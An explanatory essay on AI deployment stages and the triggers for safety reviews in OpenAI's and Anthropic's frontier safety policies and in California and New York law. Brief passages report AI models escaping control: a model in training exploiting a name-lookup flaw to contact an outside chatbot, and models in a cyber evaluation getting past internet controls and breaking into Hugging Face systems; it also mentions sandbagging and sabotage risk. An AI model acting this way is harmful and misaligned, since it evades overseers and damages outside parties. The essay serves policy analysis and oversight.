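# What counts as a deployment, and which AI launches trigger a safety review

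## Releases, safety reviews and the rules that connect them

Companies that build the most capable AI models promise to test them for dangerous abilities and check their safeguards before deployment. Some laws now also require these companies to publish reports on the testing. Deployment means making a model available for use, but policies and laws differ on whether a company's own staff count as users. They also differ on which models are capable enough to be covered, usually called "frontier" models, and on how much an old model must change before it counts as a new one. So when a company launches a model, it may be unclear whether the company's own safety policy applies.

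In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models that it said beat some of its existing ones, particularly at programming. OpenAI offered the models only through its API, which developers use to build models into their own products, and not in ChatGPT, its consumer app. It also released them without a system card, the document describing safety testing that typically accompanies its launches. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson's explanation that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". A month later, TechCrunch (2025) reported, OpenAI began adding GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, for everyone. In the meantime, AI researchers had accused the company of lowering its transparency standards.

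The spokesperson explained only why the card was missing, not whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous abilities or who had approved the launch. These are separate questions, and a lot of confusion about AI launches comes from treating them as one.

### A model's life, stage by stage

During **training**, only the developer's researchers have access to the model. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), the UK government's guide to company practice, warned that a model can do harm even at this stage if someone steals or leaks it. Since then, the risk that a model gets out by its own actions has also become concrete. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later,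 but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards.

**Testing** overlaps with training and often involves outsiders. The UK government advised companies to give independent evaluators versions of the model without its safety mitigations, and the means to train it further. This improves the tests but gives more people access to the most dangerous version of the model, so the government recommended access through an interface unless the evaluators' security is good enough for them to hold a copy. The tests themselves can also go wrong. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the one mainly responsible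 was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule that applies only at launch would not have covered it.

The next stage is **internal use**, when employees use the model in their daily work. At OpenAI, the model can then reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the source code and the company's infrastructure. It might leak confidential data or damage the systems the company uses to build its next models. OpenAI calls this stage "internal deployment" in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' summary of the document, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model must pass one safety review to enter this stage and another to leave it.

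With **partner access**, the developer gives the model to outsiders it has chosen. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, gives vetted cyber-defenders capabilities that ordinary customers do not get. The developer knows who its partners are, but it depends on their security and on their honesty about how they use the model.

A **preview** opens a system to more people, with limits. When Microsoft built its Bing Chat assistant on GPT-4, it attacked the system in-house first, then opened a limited preview. It later capped the number of exchanges in one session to keep conversations from drifting. Microsoft (2023) describes adding safety measurements as new problems came up during the preview. This is a sensible way to learn, but it exposed members of the public to those problems.

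The UK government's list of deployment stages goes straight from small-scale deployment (such as internal use) to large-scale deployment (public release through an API). It does not name partner access or previews, and many of the disputed launches fall between these two stages.

At **general availability**, anyone who signs up can use the model, including people who want to misuse it. Failures too rare to appear in testing will also appear once millions of people are using the model. Later **updates** change the model for existing users. Some are slight, such as OpenAI's January 2026 rewrite of GPT-5.2 Instant's standing instructions to make it more conversational. Others add training or tools such as web access, and the old test results may then no longer describe the model in use.

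Many models never reach the last stage, the **release of weights**, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once the weights are released, anyone can download the model, run it, remove its safeguards and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back. For that reason the UK guide recommends small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones.

Few models go through all of these stages in order. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers through the API, then added it to ChatGPT. In January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT but keep it in the API.

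### Policies, thresholds, reviews and reports

A frontier safety policy is a company's written rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. Nine are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

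OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, but if a model reaches Critical, it must have them during development, whether or not it plans a launch. A model reaches High for biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. One way a model can reach Critical for cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human involved.

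OpenAI has already had to act on the stricter level, well before there was a launch to review. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began to monitor the model during training and evaluation. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

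The safety review is the internal process that ends in a decision about release. At OpenAI, staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads it and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how harm could occur, which protections are meant to prevent it and what risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

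Those two reports are internal. Here, "safety report" means the public document that companies call a system card or model card. The UK government compared these documents to the leaflets that come with medicines. It also pointed out that a company may appropriately tell a government things it should not publish, such as detailed techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities.

### Three duties with three triggers

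Testing a model, deciding whether to release it and publishing a report are three duties. A trigger is the condition that makes one of them apply. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a different trigger for each duty.

| Duty | Trigger in OpenAI's 2025 framework | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses | Capabilities Report (internal) |
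| Decide | A Capabilities Report on a covered model; if the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report too | Recommendation, then a decision by leadership |
| Publish | A "major" deployment | Public account of the tests and the reasons for release |

OpenAI does not define "major" where it promises to publish. It could therefore test, review and approve a model without publishing anything, and still comply with its policy. So a missing system card is weak evidence that no review took place, though it does show that the company either saw no duty to publish or ignored one.

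A review can also end without a launch. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said publicly in November 2026 that it had withheld some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they did not yet meet its safety standards. Counting only system cards would leave out these decisions to wait.

Legal duties add more triggers. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with the new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own, sometimes stricter, practice. The two documents set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Testing and reporting also have different triggers. The release of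 an updated model may prompt a lighter round of tests. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises a revised report if something has "materially undermined" its grounds for accepting the risk. An update can easily lead to new tests without requiring a revised report.

A safety review can be triggered before any kind of deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company describes its guidelines for this documentation as early and the full version as a goal. But after the Hugging Face break-in, it is hard to defend making launch the first point at which a safety check is required.

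### How the rules came about

Safety review before release predates the policies. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. The board reviewed GPT-4 and other models. Microsoft then reviewed each product separately, reasoning that a model inside a product has extra protections that need their own tests. Some of the board's cases later became disputes about what counts as a launch.

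In July 2023, leading companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and on 19 September Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The British government asked other companies to publish their own policies before its AI Safety Summit that November, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published policies.

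All of this was voluntary, and OpenAI (2025) still described its summit commitments that way in February 2025. Later that year, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and New York passed its RAISE Act. The EU, which had adopted its AI Act in 2024, added a code of practice for the most capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company policies as a foundation for these laws, so loose wording in a policy can remain in law after the policy itself is gone.

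The policies keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, after two revisions in April. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, in August 2026. Anyone who judges a launch afterwards therefore needs the version that was in force on the day. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 April 2025, one day before the date on the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The model's move into ChatGPT a month later came under the new version.

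### Four questions to ask of any launch

1. **Is the model new?** A rule for new models needs some way to tell a new model from an old one with changes, usually a comparison with an earlier model. A version number settles nothing, because the company picks it.
2. **Who gets it?** The answer may be staff, partners, testers in one country or everyone. Some rules start with the first outside user and others earlier.
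3. **Through what channel?** GPT-4.1 reached developers a month before it reached ChatGPT subscribers. A rule could treat that as one deployment or two, and downloadable weights raise problems that neither channel has.
4. **Who decides whether the rule applies?** In unclear cases at OpenAI it is the Safety Advisory Group, the same body that would carry out the review. An outsider who disagrees may never learn that the group considered the question.

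## What company policies say triggers a review

OpenAI's trigger clause requires testing for a launch if the model might be dangerous enough. Anthropic's current clauses mostly set when the company must report publicly on its models' risks, and leave it largely free to decide what testing each launch needs.

For both companies, the version of the policy matters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity two weeks later, it was still using version 2, dated 15 April 2025, in which it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level.

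Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company thinks it may need a second policy on how fast research proceeds, in addition to rules against dangerous deployments.

### OpenAI: a plausible chance of reaching a threshold

OpenAI applies its framework to a "new or updated deployment" that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. The clause covers deployments, not only models, so an old model in a new setting can count.

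The rule applies based on a fixed level of danger, called High, rather than a comparison with an earlier model. A model can be twice as capable as its predecessor and still not be covered if both are far below High. The rule does cover a model that is no more capable than its predecessor if both might be at High and nobody has written a Safeguards Report.

The condition about existing reports matters more as models improve. Before Astra, OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cybersecurity. Once a Safeguards Report covers the High risks, the next model at the same level doesn't meet the general test for that threshold, unless something about it makes the old report unsuitable.

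OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

1. Every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3.
2. Any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by taking actions of its own) that substantially extends the frontier of capability. This includes significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use.
3. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the old Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies.
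4. Incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The examples don't quite match the rule. The first example covers *every* frontier model intended for outside users, with no condition about thresholds or earlier reports. Someone at OpenAI classifying a launch would be safer following that example than the rule.

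These are only examples, so a model that fits none of them can still meet the general test. If GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, as OpenAI says, it falls outside the first example, but that doesn't settle whether it met the general test. Under version 2, which was in force when GPT-4.1 moved into ChatGPT, someone still had to ask whether it had a plausible chance of reaching High, though the answer may well have been no.

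The word "unexpectedly" in the fourth example is also odd. Taken literally, it leaves out an update that OpenAI *expected* to be much more capable, though the general rule would probably cover such an update. I read the word as a sign that the drafters assumed updates are normally small and that the rule needs an exception for surprises.

A footnote to the fourth example covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing another model (quantizing means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). If OpenAI has found that the original model does not cross a High threshold, these variants ordinarily need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred".

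This presumption depends on a finding about the parent, so if OpenAI never assessed the parent, there is no finding to apply to the variant. It is also unclear what the variant is exempt from, because "additional safety measures" could mean safeguards, tests or both. OpenAI probably means both, since the footnote is attached to a clause about the scope of testing, but the words fit safeguards alone just as well.

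If OpenAI distils a small model from one it has found to be below High, no new tests are due unless somebody has grounds to suspect a jump in capability. If the parent was at High for biology, the footnote doesn't apply, and the question is whether the parent's Safeguards Report also holds for the small model. It may hold if the small model runs in the same product with the same monitoring. If OpenAI offers the small model as a download, it can't monitor how people use it, so a report that relied on monitoring would not hold for that model.

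### What happens once OpenAI's framework applies

OpenAI runs each covered model through automated tests it calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. If the Safety Advisory Group needs more evidence, it can recommend a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.

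The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because the techniques for drawing them out keep improving. A model can therefore become more dangerous in practice without being updated. The framework has no firm trigger for this case, and OpenAI promises only to watch for new techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed".

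Testing can also start earlier. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, the company applies the framework to a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of the model.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes "the final determination". It has less power over releases, on which it only advises. The group isn't independent of OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can make decisions without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

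OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. But a launch that nobody considers doubtful never reaches the group, so it need not leave any such record. If the product team wrongly judges an update to be routine, the safeguard for ambiguous cases is not applied.

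OpenAI also promises to publish information about "major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each category of risk and its reasons for deploying. If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI adds information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this, and it sets no deadline. Companies usually publish a system card less than a month after a major launch, but taking a month would not breach the framework's wording.

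### Anthropic: a calendar with two exceptions

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the company's models together, and Anthropic deliberately does not tie it to individual releases. Each report covers every model that was publicly deployed on its coverage date, which is at most 30 days before publication.

It also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use, once the company has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The relevant risks are high-stakes misalignment, where an AI system sabotages work that people trust it to do, and automated research and development. At a minimum, Anthropic includes any internal model that it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

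Under this timetable, a model could be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. If Anthropic launches a model the day after a coverage date, the report published 30 days later won't cover it, and the next one may not come out for another six months.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require a set of tests before every launch. System cards may fill that gap, but the policy mentions them only in passing, as documents that accompany releases, and does not promise to publish them. The nearest thing to a launch review is a requirement that the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, including which decisions are relevant.

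Anthropic's practice goes further than this minimum. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review process that takes place before internal deployment. Version 3.4 of the policy does not require such a review, so Anthropic could drop it without breaking a rule about launches, though it has promised to report noteworthy departures from the protections that its Risk Reports describe.

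Two exceptions force Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model between reports.

The first applies when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. The new model is therefore compared with the most capable one that has a published analysis, which may not be the latest release. This is sensible because releasing a model without an analysis doesn't raise the threshold for reviewing the next one.

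Under the clause, a model enters the comparison group if Anthropic has publicly analysed its risks in chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment *or* automated research. A published analysis of biological risks alone would therefore qualify a model. A later model of similar general ability could then launch without an off-cycle analysis of sabotage, even if nobody had published one for either model. I doubt Anthropic intends this, but replacing "or" with "and" would rule it out.

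Under the exception for internal models, Anthropic must publish within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those of any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days run from the determination, not the first day of use, so Anthropic would still have 30 days even if staff had already used the model for three months.

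In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether its decisions to deploy in-scope models internally between reports still appear reasonable. But an internal model is in scope only if the company has made a determination about it, so this check doesn't cover a model that the company overlooked.

### How much depends on the company's own determination

Informed people can disagree about such determinations. METR had access to a private version of the August Risk Report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

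On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had concluded it met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this conclusion "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

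Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the automated-research threshold. But one of the two ways to meet that threshold depends on the pace of AI progress, which is not a property of any single model. Anthropic can therefore meet the threshold as a company while none of its models is highly capable. On a strict reading, the policy would not require an outside review in that case. The text also supports a more natural reading, that the requirement exists for exactly this situation.

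### The older rule: fixed amounts of progress

Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic tied its assessments to measured progress. Its original policy required evaluations every three months. Version 2.0, from October 2024, instead required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, kept that rule.

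Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and better algorithms double its efficiency, effective compute quadruples and an assessment is due. Anthropic still uses this arithmetic in version 3.4 of its policy to explain a doubled rate of progress, giving the example of three times the compute and three times the efficiency producing a ninefold increase.

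With this kind of trigger, a developer can decide whether to test a model without first knowing whether it is dangerous. The developer needs only a record of the model's training and a calendar. The trigger also works without a launch, and a breach is easy to see because there is a deadline, which a rule about models that are "significantly more capable" does not set. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended.

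Anthropic explained the delay by saying that the extra time had produced better tests. It also found, more generally, that a three-month interval pushed its teams to evaluate often at the expense of thorough testing and better methods. That is a good argument for doubling the interval to six months, as the company did, but a weaker one for having no measurable trigger.

Other companies also adopted fixed intervals. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 provided for checks during a model's main training, between that training and deployment, and then at least every six months, to catch capabilities added by fine-tuning and new tools. Amazon, in the same month, promised to re-evaluate deployed models before any major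 update that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities. Unlike a fixed interval, this trigger requires someone to judge what the update might do.

Anthropic's rewrite also changed what follows from an assessment. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. In version 3.4, it instead promises to explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. It still commits to delay in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model, but a trigger now leads to a published argument more often than it blocks training or deployment. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

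### The clauses side by side

The table lists the duties in both companies' policies, with Anthropic's superseded rule for contrast. It leaves out OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which follows the new laws.

| Policy and duty | What it covers | Compared with what | When | Who decides whether it applies | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2: testing and review | New or updated deployments that might plausibly reach High or Critical | A fixed threshold, and the risks that existing Safeguards Reports address | Before deployment; sometimes at a checkpoint in development | Safety Advisory Group, in doubtful cases | Only for "major" deployments, with no deadline |
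| Anthropic, version 3.4: Risk Report | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones | For internal models, those in earlier Risk Reports | Every 3–6 months | The calendar; Anthropic determines which internal models to include | Yes, with redactions |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: analysis of a public model | A "significantly more capable" model | All models with a public risk analysis | When Anthropic publicly deploys it | Anthropic | Yes |
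| Anthropic, version 3.4: analysis of an internal model | A model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | All models with a public analysis of those risks | Within 30 days of the determination | Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (superseded): comprehensive assessment | Models after a set amount of progress | The state of progress at the last assessment | After 4× effective compute or six months of post-training gains | Anthropic, by calculation | Overviews of the reports |

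In every row, the company itself decides whether its trigger has been met. The triggers differ in how much room they leave for the company to make a mistake or talk itself out of a review. A date leaves very little room, a calculation of effective compute leaves some because efficiency gains are estimated, and a phrase like "significantly more capable" leaves a great deal.

### Key words without definitions

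Whether OpenAI's first example applies depends on what counts as a "frontier model", a term OpenAI illustrates with two models but doesn't define. A definition was available in the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others made in Seoul in 2024, which describe frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models.

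That definition would settle some cases, but it is flawed for this purpose because the frontier moves. A model can be more dangerous than anything that existed a year ago and still not be a frontier model, because its maker has since built a better one. Its rank among this year's models doesn't determine whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's general test avoids this problem by using fixed thresholds, but its most prominent example still depends on how a model ranks.

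Anthropic's policy refers to models deployed "publicly" and models deployed "internally" but defines neither term. A model given only to a few chosen partners isn't obviously either one. The internal clause might still cover it, since staff would presumably use the model too, but that clause applies only to misalignment and automated research. If a partners-only model were a big advance in biological weapons ability alone, no clause would clearly require Anthropic to publish an analysis before the next Risk Report, and perhaps not even then.

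OpenAI's "externally" is the better word here, because a partner is clearly outside the company. But OpenAI's policy is weak on publication. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised clearer guidance on how it would "evaluate, govern, and disclose" but did not define "major".

Both companies have set more precise thresholds elsewhere by naming a model for comparison. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In August, OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools in models "of Sol capability or higher". "Clearly exceeding" still requires judgement, but when the comparison model is named and on sale, an outsider can test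 both models and argue about the result.

Anthropic's clause on redactions offers another approach. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if it omits information that a "reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important for judging the overall risk. The officer in charge of the policy, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee the company) can make that finding alone. Anthropic did not apply the external researcher standard or the single-party rule to the question of whether a model is significantly more capable.

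### A trigger that needs its own test

A rule that requires tests after a jump in capability is circular, because the developer learns of the jump by testing. A developer that runs no tests won't detect a jump, so the rule won't require it to test.

OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly, and a distilled model loses its presumption of safety if there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. But the framework requires scalable evaluations only for covered models, even though running them on every model would be the obvious way to find out which updates to cover.

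Anthropic's clause for internal models is even more circular, because deciding whether it applies requires most of the analysis it is supposed to trigger. For public launches, the company compares models' capabilities, which general benchmarks can roughly indicate, but for internal models it compares risks. To judge whether one model's sabotage risk significantly exceeds another's, Anthropic needs to know what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what access it has and how well the monitoring works.

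In practice this isn't circular, because developers have other evidence. They run ordinary benchmarks on nearly everything for commercial reasons. They know how much computing power they used and often have a forecast of the performance it should produce. They also have results for the parent model and, after a launch, reports from users. Any of these can supply the "reason to believe" in OpenAI's footnote.

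This evidence is indirect. A higher programming score is a reasonable hint about a model's hacking ability but a poor one about its ability in biology. OpenAI also lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in evaluations than in real conditions, among the risks it is still studying. Sandbagging would defeat a quick screen as well as a full evaluation.

OpenAI found the advances in programming and cybersecurity that led to its 7 August announcement during a few days of internal evaluations of Astra. It was already evaluating Astra because it was an upcoming model, so nobody had to show a jump in capability first to justify the tests. If the same jump had occurred in something labelled an incremental update, testing would have depended on somebody noticing the jump.

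OpenAI said in that announcement that it acted because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. This suggests a second remedy, which is to act before a company is certain that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reasoned similarly in February. It determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published the sabotage report rather than rely on that determination alone.

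The triggers in version 3.4, by contrast, apply to a model that Anthropic *determines* is significantly more capable or riskier. Unclear evidence leads to a review under a "cannot rule out" rule but not under a "determine" rule. Both companies describe their tests as uncertain enough that many important cases will be unclear, so I think this choice of verb matters more than any of the missing definitions.

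### Why the companies prefer flexible wording

The companies have real reasons not to require a full review of every launch. OpenAI argues that it can now improve its models more often because advances in reasoning unlock new capabilities with less training. If each release needed months of laboratory studies and expert attacks, either releases would become much less frequent or the studies would become a formality. OpenAI's approach is to run automated tests frequently and periodically check them against deeper studies.

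OpenAI also points out that many safeguards carry over from one deployment to the next, so most launches may need few new ones. A filter that screens every request for help with biological weapons surely carries over, whichever model is behind it. Protections inside the model, such as its training to refuse, carry over less reliably because fine-tuning can change them.

Anthropic argues that one analysis can cover several models. It expects to assess similar models together in its Risk Reports, and suggests that an industry-wide system could do the same instead of requiring a new analysis for each release. It also wants to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. When it dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, it added that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or be stricter than the risk warrants, and that the most accurate tests change often.

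These arguments convince me that a small update to a well-understood model should get a short review, but they are much less convincing as reasons to leave the trigger vague. OpenAI could run its automated tests on every update and keep the deep studies for surprises, which would suit its emphasis on methods that scale. Reusing a safeguard responsibly also requires checking that it still fits the new deployment, so the argument for reuse depends on a small review having been done first.

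Anthropic's grouping rule comes closest to balancing speed with care. The company may analyse similar models together, but only "with appropriate justification for any such groupings", so there should be a written reason that a reader can dispute. OpenAI's framework does not require a similar justification from the employee who decides that an update is too small to count.

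## What the law says triggers a review

California, New York and the EU decide which models to cover mainly by how much computation went into training them. A developer knows this number before running any safety tests, so these laws avoid the circularity of a trigger like "significantly more capable", where the developer may have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. But the amount of computation doesn't reliably predict whether a model is dangerous, and even a small training run can sometimes produce a dangerous one.

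The laws also impose different duties. The EU requires testing. California and New York require publication, but leave the testing and the decision to a framework that each company writes and must then follow. The US federal government has a voluntary testing scheme whose terms it has not published.

### California: one outside user is enough

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by a computer), regardless of how the model ranks against its competitors.

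The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, and later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is now a frontier model, although neither run crossed the threshold on its own.

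A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A start-up therefore doesn't seem to become a frontier developer by fine-tuning another company's frontier model on a modest budget. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

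Large developers must publish more than other frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Only large developers must also cover risk, by summarizing their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. It allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue.

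SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't require payment. Releasing a model only through an API is a deployment, and so is giving it to one corporate customer.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 before SB 53 became law. Under SB 53, OpenAI's explanation that the model was "not a frontier model" would have meant that training it had taken no more than 10²⁶ operations, which someone with access to the training records could have checked.

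A company's own employees are not third parties, so internal use is not deployment. SB 53 is less clear about affiliates. It counts their revenue towards the $500 million threshold but does not settle whether giving a model to a sister company makes it available to a third party.

The one exception is that giving a model to outsiders does not count as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. A company doesn't have to file a report when it hires a laboratory to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The exception probably doesn't cover a bank that processes loans with an early version and sends back comments, because the bank is mainly using the model. The statute doesn't specify whose purpose counts when the developer wants feedback and the partner wants to get work done.

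### What California requires at launch

A developer must publish its transparency report no later than when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for its public accounts of major deployments, so a report published a month after deployment could comply with the framework but break the law. The developer can put the required information in a system card and may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what it removed and why.

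SB 53 doesn't define "new" or "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer's framework must describe how the company determines that a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. A large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework faces the same civil penalty, so the company in effect writes part of the law that applies to it. This arrangement is odd, but it gives outsiders a written standard to hold the company to, if the company has written one.

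SB 53 also imposes the duties to test and to decide indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer approaches setting thresholds, assessing models against them, applying safeguards, and reviewing all this as part of the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law does not require a particular test or set a maximum level of risk. A developer could find a serious risk, publish a summary of its finding and launch anyway, if its framework allowed that. It could not lawfully make materially false or misleading statements about the risk, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

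For internal use, the trigger is a regular deadline. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the lack of a public summary doesn't show that a company has failed to comply. The law's wording also leaves room for dispute about how many assessments a company must make.

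By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The current test does well on advance notice but badly on outside verification, because outsiders can usually only estimate how much computation a company has used.

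### New York: the same trigger, with registration

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as bringing the act into line with California's law.

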